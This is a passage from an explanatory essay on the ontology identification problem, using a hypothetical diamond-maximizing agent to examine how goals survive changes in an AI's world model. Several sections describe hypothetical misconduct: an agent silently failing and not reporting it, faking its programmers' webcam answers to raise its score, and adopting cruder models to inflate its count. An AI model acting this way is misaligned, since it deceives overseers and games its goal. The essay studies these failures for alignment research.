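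Carroll also restricts his claim. He leaves out dark matter, black holes and the early universe, and he lists loopholes and claims no proof. These limits matter for an agent that wants to convert distant galaxies into diamond, because dark matter makes up most of the mass in a typical galaxy. Suppose the programmers had allowed the agent to consider only universes that obey the Core Theory. If no arrangement of known particles explained the dark matter, the agent would again have to imagine a computer, this time one built from ordinary matter and simulating whatever dark matter really is.

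One could require every hypothesis to describe ordinary matter in the terms of the Core Theory, without restricting how it describes everything else. This would need a model with at least two levels and a reliable connection between them. According to Arbital's article, nobody had a formalism for such models, even assuming unlimited computing power.

### How bad a wrong assumption would be

Arbital accepts that a diamond maximizer written with today's physics might not fail the way AIXI-atomic does. But it argues that a design that breaks down when its physics is wrong still relies on an assumption, and that designers should at least mark that assumption prominently.

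This reply is modest by itself, because someone who thinks the assumption has a 1 percent chance of failing could build the agent anyway and expect to lose only 1 percent of the diamond. But the way the agent would fail makes the risk harder to manage than that figure suggests. The agent behaves correctly until it discovers the new physics, so testing it under the old physics would not expose the fault. It has no reason to avoid the experiment that leads to the discovery, because every outcome in a non-atomic universe has the same utility whether or not it runs the experiment. Afterward it has no reason to report a problem either. By then it may control a lot of machinery, which it will use in pursuit of carbon atoms that don't exist.

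A commenter under the Arbital article objected to the whole design, arguing that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example. Because diamond seems so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, which the commenter considered a dead end for other reasons. An agent that learned from experience what its words refer to could keep learning after a change of physics, and its concept of a programmer would adjust along with its other beliefs. Six months later the commenter added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection.

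The complaint is a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic, which nobody proposed to build, but a weaker objection to the general problem. Learning what a word refers to improves the agent's beliefs about diamond, but a designer still has to connect those beliefs to the quantity the agent maximizes. Soares's system also learns from examples, and it fails to make that connection. The commenter granted that getting agents to care about things in the world seems to be a real problem, and objected mainly to this way of describing and attacking it.

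### New formats before new physics

The settled-physics objection does not apply to changes in how an agent stores what it knows. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms. AIXI-atomic can keep a separate entry for each of them because it runs on a hypercomputer, but an agent with a real computer would soon replace the entries with a single record of the diamond's material, mass and shape. That record is just as accurate for almost every purpose, but it contains no type-6 objects, so the utility function counts zero diamond even though no law of physics has changed.

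The agent's priorities would then depend on how it represented the world. A planet of solid diamond stored as one record would score nothing, while a few thousand atoms that it modeled individually, perhaps for a chemistry experiment, would score a few thousand. If such changes come well before any new physics, as Yudkowsky expects, a real diamond maximizer would lose track of its goal even if Carroll's argument were entirely correct.

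This reply applies only to agents that have to economize on computation. The thought experiment gives the agent unlimited computing power, so the case against a hard-coded definition there has to rest on the possibility that the physics changes. Changes of format may also be easier to handle than changes of theory. If each update came with a defined translation between the old and new representations, the utility function could use it to move from the list of atoms to the record. Arbital makes a similar point, and counts ontology identification among the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice, provided the programmers can keep up with the updates or the routine ones leave some levels of the model intact. For a system that learns its own representations, someone would have to design the learning process to keep track of these translations.

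## Deciding what counts as diamond after a discovery

A chemist in 1910 who wanted diamonds would still have wanted them after learning about the nucleus. She would have concluded that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and that her diamonds had always been made of such atoms. This step would have been common sense for her, but an artificial agent would need a formula for it. Arbital calls the agent's version of the step utility rebinding. The agent replaces its atomic model with a nuclear one, redefines the "carbon atoms" in its utility function as nuclei with exactly six protons and bonds as shared electrons, and scores outcomes in the new model.

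De Blanc's paper contains a candidate formula for a narrow class of models, so Arbital's statement four years later that none existed was slightly too strong.

### Translating a goal between two small models

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings. To carry a goal from the old model to the new one, he looks for a translation φ, which gives, for each new state s, a probability for every old state r. The new utility is the average of the old utilities:

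U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U_old(r)

He chooses φ and a reverse translation that together minimize prediction errors. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly what the new model predicts. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should predict nearly the same sensor readings.

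In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search for a translation between the two models ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. This translation matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third. It divides the new middle square almost equally between the old second square (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The right end of the longer corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is the desired result.

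Suppose the agent's goal had instead been to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation gives that square a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503, so an agent that found the second square blocked would go and stand in the middle. That may be right, but the 0.503 comes from a search for small prediction errors, and nobody has considered whether a square missing from the old corridor deserves half credit. Colthurst (2013) complains in general terms that the translated function has the right form but probably isn't the one the agent wants. De Blanc warns that his method takes too much computation for large models. Unlimited computing power would remove that obstacle, but the translation would still give the middle square half credit.

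### Counting bonds in real materials

Suppose the agent applies Yudkowsky's four-bond rule to nuclei and electrons. The rule fits ordinary diamond, in which each atom has four neighbors at the corners of a tetrahedron, according to teaching notes from the science-education center SERC (2006). Counting bonds gives less clear results elsewhere.

| Material | Carbon atoms that count |
|---|---|
| Interior of a diamond | all |
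| Outermost layer of a diamond | none |
| Neopentane | 1 of 5 |
| Adamantane | 0 of 10 |
| Interior of hexagonal diamond | all |
| Interior of BC8 carbon | all |
| Hexamethylbenzene dication | 5 of 12, or none |

Neopentane is a gas at room temperature, but the central carbon atom in its molecule is bonded to four other carbon atoms, so that atom counts as diamond. Adamantane has the cage shape of a small piece of the diamond lattice, but none of its carbon atoms is bonded to more than three other carbon atoms, so none of them counts.

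The last row of the table depends on what "bonded" means. ThinkIB's *Carbon atoms can bond to more than four other carbon atoms* describes an ion in which six carbon atoms form a five-sided pyramid, each with one more carbon attached. The atom at the tip has six carbon neighbors but only four outer electrons to share with them, so its bonds are long and weak. If these count as bonds, each of the five base atoms has exactly four carbon neighbors and counts as diamond; otherwise, no atom in the ion does.

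Most of these oddities would not affect a maximizer. No arrangement can score more than one point per carbon atom at any moment, and a large diamond comes very close. In a one-carat stone cut as a cube, only about one atom in seven million lies on the surface. The same carbon would score a fifth as much in neopentane and at most five-twelfths as much in the ion, so the agent would make those only if it couldn't make crystals. Dust has a larger share of its atoms on the surface, so the agent has a slight reason to prefer large stones, which is the opposite of the incentive to shrink paperclips.

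Hexagonal diamond and BC8 matter more because the rule ranks them equally with ordinary diamond, so the agent would choose among the three by how few resources they take to make and how long they last. Hexagonal diamond has the same tetrahedra as ordinary diamond, stacked differently. *Supercomputer Simulations of Super-Diamond Suggest a Path to Its Creation* (Stark, 2024) reports on attempts to make BC8, a form of carbon that nobody had observed at the time. Theory predicts that BC8 resists compression 30 percent better than diamond and is the most stable form of carbon above 10 million atmospheres. The agent might also make BC8 without trying if it piled up enough carbon, because physicists expect to find BC8 at the centers of carbon-rich planets.

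BC8 is a hard case for Yudkowsky's proviso that the highest score must not go to something nobody would call diamond. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a goal that clearly fails such a test, in which an agent told to produce smiles converts all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces, which the programmers obviously did not want. There may be no clear answer for BC8. Stark calls it "not diamond, but very similar" and adds that it could be classified as a super-diamond. A manufacturer of drill bits might be happy with it, while a jeweler, whose customers may already object to laboratory-grown stones, might not. A programmer can exclude BC8 by adding a condition on how neighboring tetrahedra fit together, but she first has to know about BC8 and decide whether it should count.

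### Carbon-14

The programmers of 1910 could in principle have written such a condition, because it mentions only whole atoms. They could not have written a rule about carbon-14, because atoms in their model have no parts and so no neutrons to count. Once the agent has a nuclear model, it has to decide whether a nucleus with six protons and eight neutrons counts as carbon for its goal. Such an atom is heavier than the common carbon-12, which has two fewer neutrons, but it forms the same kinds of bonds.

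The agent could know the mass, chemistry and radioactivity of carbon-14 perfectly and still not know whether carbon-14 adds to its score, because nobody had the isotope in mind when they wrote the goal. Arbital concludes that rebinding a utility function decides a question of value. People who agree on the physics have defined diamond differently. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, whereas the detailed forum definition limits the share of carbon-14.

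Over long periods, the choice about carbon-14 makes little practical difference, because it decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. Each decay removes up to five atoms from the count, because the decayed atom is no longer carbon and its four neighbors are left with only three carbon neighbors each. An agent planning for billions of years would avoid carbon-14 under either rule.

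The choice about carbon-13, which is stable and makes up about 1 percent of natural carbon, would have larger effects. If only carbon-12 counted as carbon, an atom would score only when it and its four neighbors were carbon-12, and about 5 percent of the atoms in a natural diamond would no longer score. The agent would then have a reason to take existing diamonds apart and rebuild them.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

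Arbital compares the carbon-14 question with whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something people should care about a great deal. We are used to valuing whole human minds. Then we learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Their brains resemble ours but have a smaller frontal cortex, and they can plan and empathize but lack recursive language. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also decides whether chimpanzees are people, perhaps without noticing.

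Arbital overstates the similarity between the chimpanzee and carbon-14 cases by calling them exactly analogous. People could argue about chimpanzees long before they knew anything about the frontal cortex, but nobody could single out carbon-14 before modern physics. Far less also depends on how the isotopes are classified. But in both cases, a complete description of the parts doesn't settle which combinations matter. This is awkward for the thought experiment, which uses diamond to keep complicated values out, because a few questions about what matters return as soon as the agent learns that carbon has parts.

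Arbital therefore suggests separating a formal part of rebinding from the reclassification of borderline cases. One question is how an agent would redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope. Another is how, if there are other isotopes, it could attach its goal at least to carbon-12 and recognize the rest as cases to ask about. In de Blanc's corridor, the near-even split of the middle square could warn the agent that the case is doubtful. But carbon-14 behaves so much like the old type-6 atom that a structural match might well classify it as carbon without any warning.

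A system may need to know what people value just to recognize the doubtful cases. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one participant imagines surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves, because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-imaged diamond would be fine. How would a system know that mirroring is harmless for diamonds and fatal for dogs, while moving or rotating is harmless for both, unless it knew what we want from each? The dog example is harder to dismiss than the diamond one, which is weak because a perfect diamond crystal is identical to its mirror image, so geometry alone can settle the matter.

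Another participant replied that ambiguous cases can stay unresolved, as long as the system steers toward outcomes that clearly qualify. A diamond maximizer could do this easily by making only ordinary diamond from carbon-12. But an agent that maximizes a total has to assign the unresolved cases some value, and if that value is zero, it will treat them as raw material. This effectively settles the question the agent was supposed to leave open, which hardly matters for carbon-14 but would be terrible for chimpanzees.

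### Kinds of revision

Rebinding is harder after some discoveries than after others. Rao Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* sorts the possible revisions of an agent's model by how the new model relates to the old one, and each kind of revision has a counterpart in the diamond case.

In a simple reduction, a bridge law (distinct from the bridging laws of AIXI-atomic) identifies a thing in the old theory with a thing in the new one. If all carbon nuclei were alike, "a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons" would be a bridge law, and the agent could rewrite its goal by substitution. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* adds the principle that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. For example, someone who values warmth should still value it after learning that heat is the disordered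 motion of particles. The article recommends this default but describes a person who no longer valued warmth at all as equally consistent. The argument relies on feelings about warmth that people still have after the discovery. AIXI-atomic has no such feelings, so its designers would have to build in the default.

Sometimes one kind of thing can be realized in several ways. Pärnpuu's example is pain, which may correspond to different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee. Carbon is another example once the agent knows about isotopes. Pärnpuu suggests that an agent might pick the mapping with the most explanatory power in the situation at hand. A chemist explaining bonds would group all the isotopes together, while an archaeologist dating a bone would separate them, so the agent can apply this test only after somebody has chosen what to explain.

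The hardest kind involves theories that Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, calls incommensurable, meaning that they account for the same data but their concepts have no logical relation. His example is Newton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity, which differ on time, and the diamond score depends on time. In Newton's mechanics a diamond lasts a definite number of years, but in relativity someone has to choose a clock, as Yudkowsky did when he measured time along each atom's path. "Incommensurable" seems too strong here, because a clock on the ground would give almost the same score for slow-moving diamonds, although the choice matters for fast ones.

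A model can also grow while its categories stay the same, which Pärnpuu calls a change of environmental context. Suppose an agent that runs a diamond press has a model that covers only the factory, and it then learns astronomy. Its concept of diamond doesn't change, but nobody has told it whether its goal extends to other planets. Pärnpuu proposes that the agent simulate its success under both models and keep the one under which it does better. For a maximizer, this test would nearly always favor the larger model, because the larger world contains more carbon, regardless of what the factory's owners intended.

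When the social context changes, people start using a word differently. Pärnpuu puts the personhood of primates in this category, whereas Arbital explains it by the discovery that minds have parts. For diamond, an example would be jewelers changing which stones they call diamonds. An agent could learn of such a change by listening to people, but in 1910 listening would not have helped it with an isotope that nobody had heard of.

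A goal may also concern something that does not exist. Pärnpuu calls such goals warrantless and treats them as a special case outside his classification. He imagines someone in the Middle Ages building a machine to eradicate disease by killing witches. Likewise, programmers might believe that diamonds sparkle because of a fluid inside them and tell the agent to maximize the fluid. *Rescuing the utility function* discusses a similar mistake, the old belief that heat was a fluid called caloric. With the diamond fluid, one could give up the value, look for the nearest real thing to the fluid, or go back to whatever made people want it. The last option seems right here, since the programmers presumably liked sparkling stones. But an agent that contains only the finished utility function has no record of their reasons.

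Pärnpuu expects most real cases to combine several of these kinds, so the agent would also have to work out which kinds it was facing. He offers only hints about how to do this.

### Asking the programmers

An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask the people who built it. Arbital recommends this over averaging across the possible interpretations. If an agent gave even odds that carbon-14 counts, averaging would make it treat each carbon-14 atom as half an atom of diamond indefinitely, whereas asking once could resolve the uncertainty.

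Before the agent can ask its programmers what "carbon" refers to in its new ontology, it has to find them, and its goal may define them in terms of the old one. It may have been told that programmers are made of carbon atoms, and now it finds only quantum fields. It would have to work out what "programmer" refers to before anyone could help it with "carbon," and if it needed help with that too, it would again have to identify someone to ask.

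The designers could stop this regress by defining the programmers as whoever answers through a particular webcam. A discovery in physics wouldn't upset that definition, because the format of the camera data would stay the same. But the agent could fake the answers, just as it could put a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera, and it would have a motive, since a ruling that graphite counts as diamond might raise its score enormously. A broader definition, under which the programmers could replace the webcam, has to refer to people in the world, so the agent would still need to rebind it after such a discovery. A note in Arbital's article advises designers to record the dependency whichever definition they choose.

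The commenter who objected to hard-coded models of diamond argued that an agent that had learned the word "programmer" from experience could find its programmers again under the new physics. If so, the regress might not arise. This is plausible, since physicists still recognized their colleagues after the discovery of the nucleus. But the agent must also translate its question from its new model into terms the programmers understand. For carbon-14 it could explain what a neutron is, but if no human had thought of the new theory, the translation might be as hard as the rebinding it was meant to help with.

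Arbital also suggests that an agent might identify its programmers as the agents that caused its code to exist. That description mentions neither atoms nor webcams, so it might still apply after the agent revises its model of physics. But to use it, the agent would need a world model in which it could look up the causes of things. AIXI models the world with arbitrary programs, which provide no general way to do this.

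## World models whose contents a goal can refer to

AIXI considers every computable explanation of its inputs, so diamond has no fixed representation that a goal can refer to. AIXI-atomic has such a representation but can't describe our universe. Arbital proposes a compromise called a transparent prior, under which the agent's hypotheses can still account for any computable history of sensor data, but each must have a form whose parts a programmer can find and a utility function can refer to.

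### Networks of variables

Arbital's example, which the article calls unrealistic, is the dynamic Bayesian network. Such a network describes the world as a set of variables whose values change from one time step to the next. Arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences. A table for each variable gives the probability of its values, given the values of its "parents," the variables whose arrows point to it. The probability of a whole history is the product of these entries:

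P(history) = Πₜ Πᵢ P(xᵢₜ | parents of xᵢₜ)

Here xᵢₜ is the value of variable i at time t.

A model of the room with the hidden furnace needs three variables besides the agent's action. D is the number of diamonds behind the wall, F is whether the furnace is lit, and C is the camera image. The action influences F, and D and F together influence D at the next step, because a lit furnace burns the diamonds. Neither D nor F influences C. A utility function can add up D over time, which gives different totals for the full room and the empty one.

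If the agent had learned the network itself, the variables would have numbers instead of names. But the programmer would know where to find the list of variables and which ones influence which. She could even look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, though that approach has its own difficulties.

Arbital describes the hope of a richer language than this, one with objects, causal relations and a hierarchy of categories based on similarity. The simplest hypothesis that fitted the data might then contain a category for diamond, because stating the hardness and density of diamond once takes fewer bits than stating them for every stone. Diamond might be Category #803,844. The programmer wouldn't know the number in advance, but she would know how to read the list of categories to find it.

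This is a guess about what the simplest model of our universe looks like. It is a better guess for diamond than for most things people care about. Kehrenberg (2025), in *An introduction to modular induction and some attempts to solve it*, expects almost any method of building models from readable parts to find the same physical concepts as people do, but is less hopeful about abstract ones such as friendship. (Research on natural latents tries to say when two models must share a concept.)

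### Searching by description

The programmer still has to pick out the right category. Arbital suggests having a program search for things that match a structural description. Each must be made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and must share some of the first kind with four others like itself in a tetrahedral arrangement. The three kinds are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the search doesn't use their names. The agent could repeat the search after every revision of its model, which would be a form of utility rebinding.

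A description of diamond can be too general or too detailed. "Things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern" works for both atomic and nuclear models, but it also fits silicon crystals and, if hydrogen bonds count, ordinary ice. Counting each atom's parts excludes both, but then the search finds nothing in a model like AIXI-atomic's, whose atoms have no parts. Arbital's version requires six neutrons, which restricts diamond to carbon-12 without asking anyone whether other isotopes should count. It also accepts diamond made of antimatter, whose parts have the same numbers and arrangement.

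The programmer has to understand the modeling language well enough to guess how it will represent carbon. Even a simple search for atoms with six electrons can fail. A carbon atom inside a diamond has two unshared electrons and shares eight with its neighbors, four of which it contributed. If the model assigns each shared electron to a single atom, the search finds six electrons. If the model lists shared electrons under both atoms, the search finds ten and rejects the diamond.

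Rerunning the search can also give the agent an incentive to adopt a cruder model. If it judges its plans by what future searches will return, it has a reason to switch to a model that puts carbon and silicon in one category, because the search would then count silicon too. Arbital's list of problems to solve includes making the agent treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its own choices can't change. That would remove the incentive, but it helps only where history contains an answer, and in 1910 there was no answer to whether carbon-14 counted as carbon.

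Arbital outlines a series of toy problems to start with. In the first, an agent learns a simple network, and its goal concerns the cause of the cause of its sensor data. A program has to find that target in whatever network the agent has learned. In 2012, Hibbard's agent had come fairly close to this by inferring a third variable from two visible ones. Later problems in Arbital's series add discoveries that change the model while the agent is running, and environments that several networks describe equally well.

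### When a readable model runs an unreadable program

Arbital's author expects dynamic Bayesian networks to be general enough to represent any Turing machine with bounded memory, but cites no proof. The construction seems simple. Each bit of the machine's memory becomes an on-off variable, with arrows to the bits it affects at the next step.

The same construction shows how a transparent prior can fail. The programmer can see that variable 40,017 is on and what turned it on, but the variable stands for one bit in the memory of a program she can't interpret. According to Arbital, this could happen if the network has no natural way to represent the environment except by simulating something else.

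Favoring simple hypotheses doesn't rule this out. Suppose a direct description of the world takes 50,000 bits in the readable language. An interpreter for arbitrary programs takes 2,000 bits in the same language, and a program that makes the same predictions takes 45,000. Together they take 47,000 bits, so this hypothesis starts out 2³⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the readable one. The readable description starts out more probable only if it is less than 2,000 bits longer than the program, which is a small margin for a model of the universe.

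If the programmers forbade interpreters, the language couldn't represent a running program, so it couldn't represent the laptops in the real world. The language would have to allow simulations inside the world while preventing the world itself from being one, and it is hard to see how to separate the two cases.

### Life inside Life

Conway's Game of Life has a working example of this failure. Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. In each generation, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Between autumn 2005 and spring 2006, Brice Due built a Life pattern that behaves like a single cell. According to *OTCA metapixel*, an archived wiki page about it, one metapixel occupies a tile of 2,048 × 2,048 cells and takes 35,328 generations to complete one step. *Life Universe* (2023), a technical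 account of a real-time Life simulation, gives the same figures. (The pattern itself is 2,058 cells wide, because neighboring tiles overlap at the edges.)

A metapixel can also follow other rules. Two columns of nine positions, one column for births and one for survival, encode its rule by whether each position contains a small pattern called an eater. This allows 2¹⁸, or 262,144, different rules.

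Suppose some programmers want as many live cells as possible and believe that their world obeys the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Every hypothesis they give their agent is a Life grid, together with a choice of which cell the sensor reads and how often. These hypotheses are about as readable as a model can be, and the utility function counts the live cells in them.

Then the agent sees a dead cell with six live neighbors come alive. The world follows a slightly different rule, so no Life grid represents it directly. But a Life grid built from metapixels set to the new rule fits the data if the sensor reads one cell of a metapixel's display area every 35,328 generations. This grid corresponds to the giant computer in AIXI-atomic's story.

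The goal now has different values at the two levels. The wiki page lists 64,691 cells for the pattern, so an area that is completely dead in the real world may contain tens of thousands of live cells per tile in the agent's model. The difference doesn't matter for some choices. Switching a metapixel on, for example, probably raises both counts, because it fills the display with streams of small moving patterns. But the lower-level count would be much higher if each tile were filled with square blocks of four live cells, set one cell apart, which never change. A tile fits 683 rows of 683 blocks, which contain about 1.87 million live cells, nearly 29 times as many as the metapixel. The agent would therefore prefer a grid where these blocks had replaced the metapixels, even though nothing would remain of the world its programmers had in mind.

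A search by description doesn't help here, because if the metapixels follow Life's own rule, "a cell that comes alive when exactly three of its neighbors are alive" describes the cells at both levels. There can also be more than two levels. In 2016 Adam P. Goucher presented a blinker, a three-cell pattern that repeats every two steps, built from metapixels that were themselves built from metapixels. It takes 2 × 35,328² = 2,496,135,168 generations to repeat, and its top level has three live cells throughout.

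In *Ontology in the Game of Life*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart tries to make talk of levels precise. He builds the glider, a small moving pattern, out of sets of cells, and argues that the method extends to more realistic physical systems. With definitions like these, a goal could refer exactly to objects at any level, but somebody would still have to choose the level.

### Compressing a world into parts

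In a post, Kehrenberg tries to find a form of hypothesis that stays readable. The motivating example is a function that takes the state of the world and returns the mass of diamond in it. Kehrenberg starts by ignoring change over time and assuming that the agent can see every cell or atom.

The first scheme compresses patterns in the Game of Life that never change. It stores each repeated pattern once, as a prototype, and replaces every copy with a pointer. Prototypes can contain smaller prototypes, and the best model has the smallest file. Kehrenberg thinks this might work for simple objects such as the beehive, a ring of six live cells, but it requires exact repetition. Attaching a tail to a beehive in four different ways produces the same kind of object, but the scheme can't group the four versions together. It couldn't group oak trees either, because no two match atom for atom.

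A later scheme by Kehrenberg uses functions that generate objects from an input. An oak-leaf function would return an average leaf when given no input, and increasingly unusual leaves for longer inputs. To stop a single function from describing the whole world, Kehrenberg limits the complexity of each function but lets it call simpler ones.

This scheme also fails because one of the functions can be a general-purpose interpreter whose input is a program for the entire world. A stricter limit might not help, because several short functions could together make up an interpreter. Limiting the inputs would exclude any complicated object that doesn't divide into independent parts. Kehrenberg considers the problem unsolved, especially for worlds that change or obey quantum mechanics.

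### Models with more than one level

An agent that knew about both cells and metapixels, and how they correspond, could at least represent the choice between them. Realistic agents need models with several levels anyway, and a diamond maximizer's utility function should return the same value whichever level the agent uses.

According to Arbital, even a purely theoretical prior over models with two levels, and some meaningful way of switching between the levels, would be major progress. One such model is easy to write by hand, but it is hard to define probabilities over all of them so that the agent can learn the levels and their connection from evidence. The agent must also be able to leave most of the lower level blank.

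A note in the article suggests trying this with half adders, circuits that add two binary digits and output a sum digit and a carry digit. Suppose a chip contains a million of them, and the upper level of the agent's model says only that each one adds. Then one adder outputs 0 with no carry for 1 + 1. The agent has to look at the logic gates inside that adder, where it may conclude that the carry gate is stuck at 0. An adder with this fault still gives the right output for the other three pairs of inputs, so the agent should now be a little less sure of every adder it hasn't seen add 1 + 1, even though it has modeled the gates of only one. People reason like this without much trouble.

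Later work supplies only parts of the prior requested on Arbital. Kehrenberg's prototypes form levels, but only for exact patterns in a world that never changes. In a more recent forum discussion of ontology identification, a participant said a solution would still need a natural way to connect two models, so that one could identify the same diamond in both.

High-level objects may be more stable in real physics than in the Game of Life. A commenter under Kehrenberg's post points out that temperature and pressure are useful in our world because many microscopic states behave alike on a large scale. Life lacks the conservation laws that make this possible. Moving one atom hardly affects a diamond, whereas changing one cell can wreck a metapixel. This is a good reason to expect an agent's model to have a stable upper level that contains diamonds, but it doesn't explain how to write a utility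 function that identifies them there.

### Judging designs by simulation

*Brute-forcing the universe* (Martín Soto, 2022) proposes a method that doesn't rely on the agent's world model. Programmers would use unlimited computing power to simulate what every possible design for an artificial agent would do to the universe, then build the one that produces the most diamond.

Physicists write the simulator using the best laws they have. They enter known facts about the Earth and readings from reliable sensors, and the computer discards every simulated history that conflicts with them. If the simulator isn't detailed enough to show atoms, it identifies diamond by its large-scale properties or the processes that form it. Soto also averages over slightly altered versions of the simulated universe, which should favor generally capable agents over devices that exploit a quirk of one simulation.

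This avoids the problem of the unknown map. The score applies to the simulated universe, whose format the physicists know, so nobody has to find diamond in the winning agent's own model. But the territory is still unknown, and Soto concedes that the physics is fixed once the search begins and that a design relying on undiscovered physics would do badly in the simulation and lose. A design that wins under the old physics but does something else after a discovery is more worrying, since no simulation would include that discovery.

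The proposal also needs physicists to use the computer repeatedly while they improve the simulator, which Soto acknowledges may count as cheating. A search this large could turn up simulated beings that try to manipulate the people examining the results. Soto gives the idea about a 30 percent chance of working if there are no further important problems, and at most 15 percent overall.

### A goal about computations

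In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a more general theory that lets each hypothesis have its own ontology of physical states. A hypothesis combines beliefs about those states with beliefs about the outputs of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because it uses sets of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesian reasoning uses one. Kosoy explained the theory in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP in April 2022.

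In this theory, goals carry over from one ontology to another because they refer to computations. According to a reply in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the agent's loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. If two hypotheses describe matter differently but both imply that the universe runs a certain program, a goal about that program applies under both.

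A goal about diamonds is hard to express in this scheme because the loss function doesn't take physical states as an argument. A reader of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* asked how the physical states were supposed to solve ontology identification, since the bridge transform removes them before the agent evaluates its loss. If a diamond were defined as a computation, such as the interaction of carbon atoms in a lattice, a simulated diamond would satisfy the goal as well as a real one. Exact copies of a computation also count only once, unless they are part of a larger computation, so a second, identical diamond would add nothing.

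The exception allows a workaround, since the goal could be defined as the number of diamonds in one enormous computation, the whole history of the universe. But the utility function would then have to identify diamonds inside a program of unknown format, which is the problem AIXI had. The theory can therefore express a diamond goal only if the designer has already identified diamond in some other way.

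The original version also had a monotonicity requirement, under which running more computations could never make an outcome worse. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) calls this the theory's biggest limitation and removes it. The change matters for goals that include preventing something, whereas a diamond maximizer's goal is only to make more diamond.

### Programs that resemble pictures

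A contributor to the forum discussion mentioned above proposed a much tighter restriction in 2025. The agent would consider only programs whose internal structure resembles simple statistical patterns in its sensor data. In the contributor's example, some simple program describes how dog-shaped patches of pixels look and move. If dogs are real, the argument goes, a program with a very similar structure describes the physical objects that cause those patches. Finding the most dog-like thing in that second program should then be easy.

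Another participant suggested formalizing this with the Kolmogorov structure function, which describes a piece of data in two stages, first as a member of a simple set and then by its position in that set. The proposer replied that a set of videos doesn't contain the dogs themselves. A program that generates the set might model atoms, with dogs as stable clouds of atoms, but the structure function wouldn't locate those clouds. The proposal still lacks a definition of when a program resembles a pattern in pixels.

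This approach would probably work better for dogs than for diamonds. A polished diamond and a good imitation produce nearly the same pixels, whereas a rough diamond looks like an ordinary pebble. A camera image doesn't show that each carbon atom has four neighbors at the corners of a tetrahedron, so the program that most resembles the image might not represent this structure. The programmers could loosen the restriction to allow atoms and quantum fields, but they would then have to make sure that it still excluded interpreters. If they kept it tight, the agent might end up like AIXI-atomic, with a readable model that doesn't match the world it is in.

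## Defining diamond by its causes and effects

People could recognize diamond by what it does long before anyone knew its composition. A cut stone sparkles, scratches glass, and quickly draws heat from anything warmer that touches it. A programmer could define the agent's goal the same way, as making more of whatever causes these pictures, leaves these scratches and conducts heat this well. The definition doesn't mention atoms or nuclei, so it would still have a referent after new discoveries about them.

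### Replacing the unknown term with a variable

The philosopher David Lewis gave the general form of such definitions in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). A new theory often introduces a term alongside words we already understand. Lewis replaces the new term with a variable and asks which values of the variable would make the theory true. If there is exactly one, the term names it.

For diamond, let R(x) mean "material x causes these pictures, scratches glass and conducts heat at least this well." Then

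diamond = the y such that, for every x, R(x) if and only if x = y

The formula requires that y fill the role and that nothing else does.

One of Lewis's examples shows why the definition still applies after scientists learn what the defined thing is made of. Physiologists posit a hormone as the substance that certain cells secrete and that regulates certain reactions, without knowing its composition. Later, biochemists find that a substance with a known formula fits this description and that those cells secrete nothing else. Lewis concludes from the definition and these findings that the hormone is that substance. Philosophers had usually treated such an identification as a separate assumption, a bridge law that scientists adopt to simplify their theory.

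An agent that replaced its atomic model with a nuclear one could likewise look for whatever fills the diamond role in the new model. It would find crystals of nuclei with six protons, together with their electrons. The role also settles some borderline cases. A crystal of carbon-14 would look much the same and scratch the same things, so it would probably count as diamond without anyone having to decide that separately.

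But Lewis assumes that the older words are already understood. The programmer understands "glass" and "scratches," but somebody would also have to locate glass and scratches in the agent's model. Only the agent's actions and sensor data have a format fixed in advance. Lewis doesn't limit the older words to reports of observations, and he writes that he would not be surprised if someone who did "ran into trouble with multiple realizations," meaning that several things would fit the definition. An agent that starts from a webcam feed is limited to observations in this way.

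### Three tests and three stones

Jewelers sell two common imitations of diamond, cubic zirconia and synthetic moissanite (silicon carbide). *Synthetic Moissanite* (Nassau, McClure and colleagues, 1997) examined 23 cut moissanites shortly before the material went on general sale. The table combines its data with a heat test result for cubic zirconia from *Cubic Zirconia vs Diamond*, a guide by the dealer Whiteflash.

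| Test | Diamond | Moissanite | Cubic zirconia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a clear, sparkling stone | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardness on the Mohs scale | 10 | 9.25 | 8 to 8.5 |
| Passes a thermal probe | yes | yes | no |
| Sets off the moissanite tester | yes | no | yes |

All three stones pass the appearance test, at least to an untrained eye. A gemologist with a magnifier can see that the edges of a moissanite's back facets look doubled, but customers often miss this. *Synthetic moissanite imitating rough diamond* (Tsang, 2017) describes a 9.71-carat moissanite that somebody submitted to a Gemological Institute of America (GIA) laboratory as a rough diamond.

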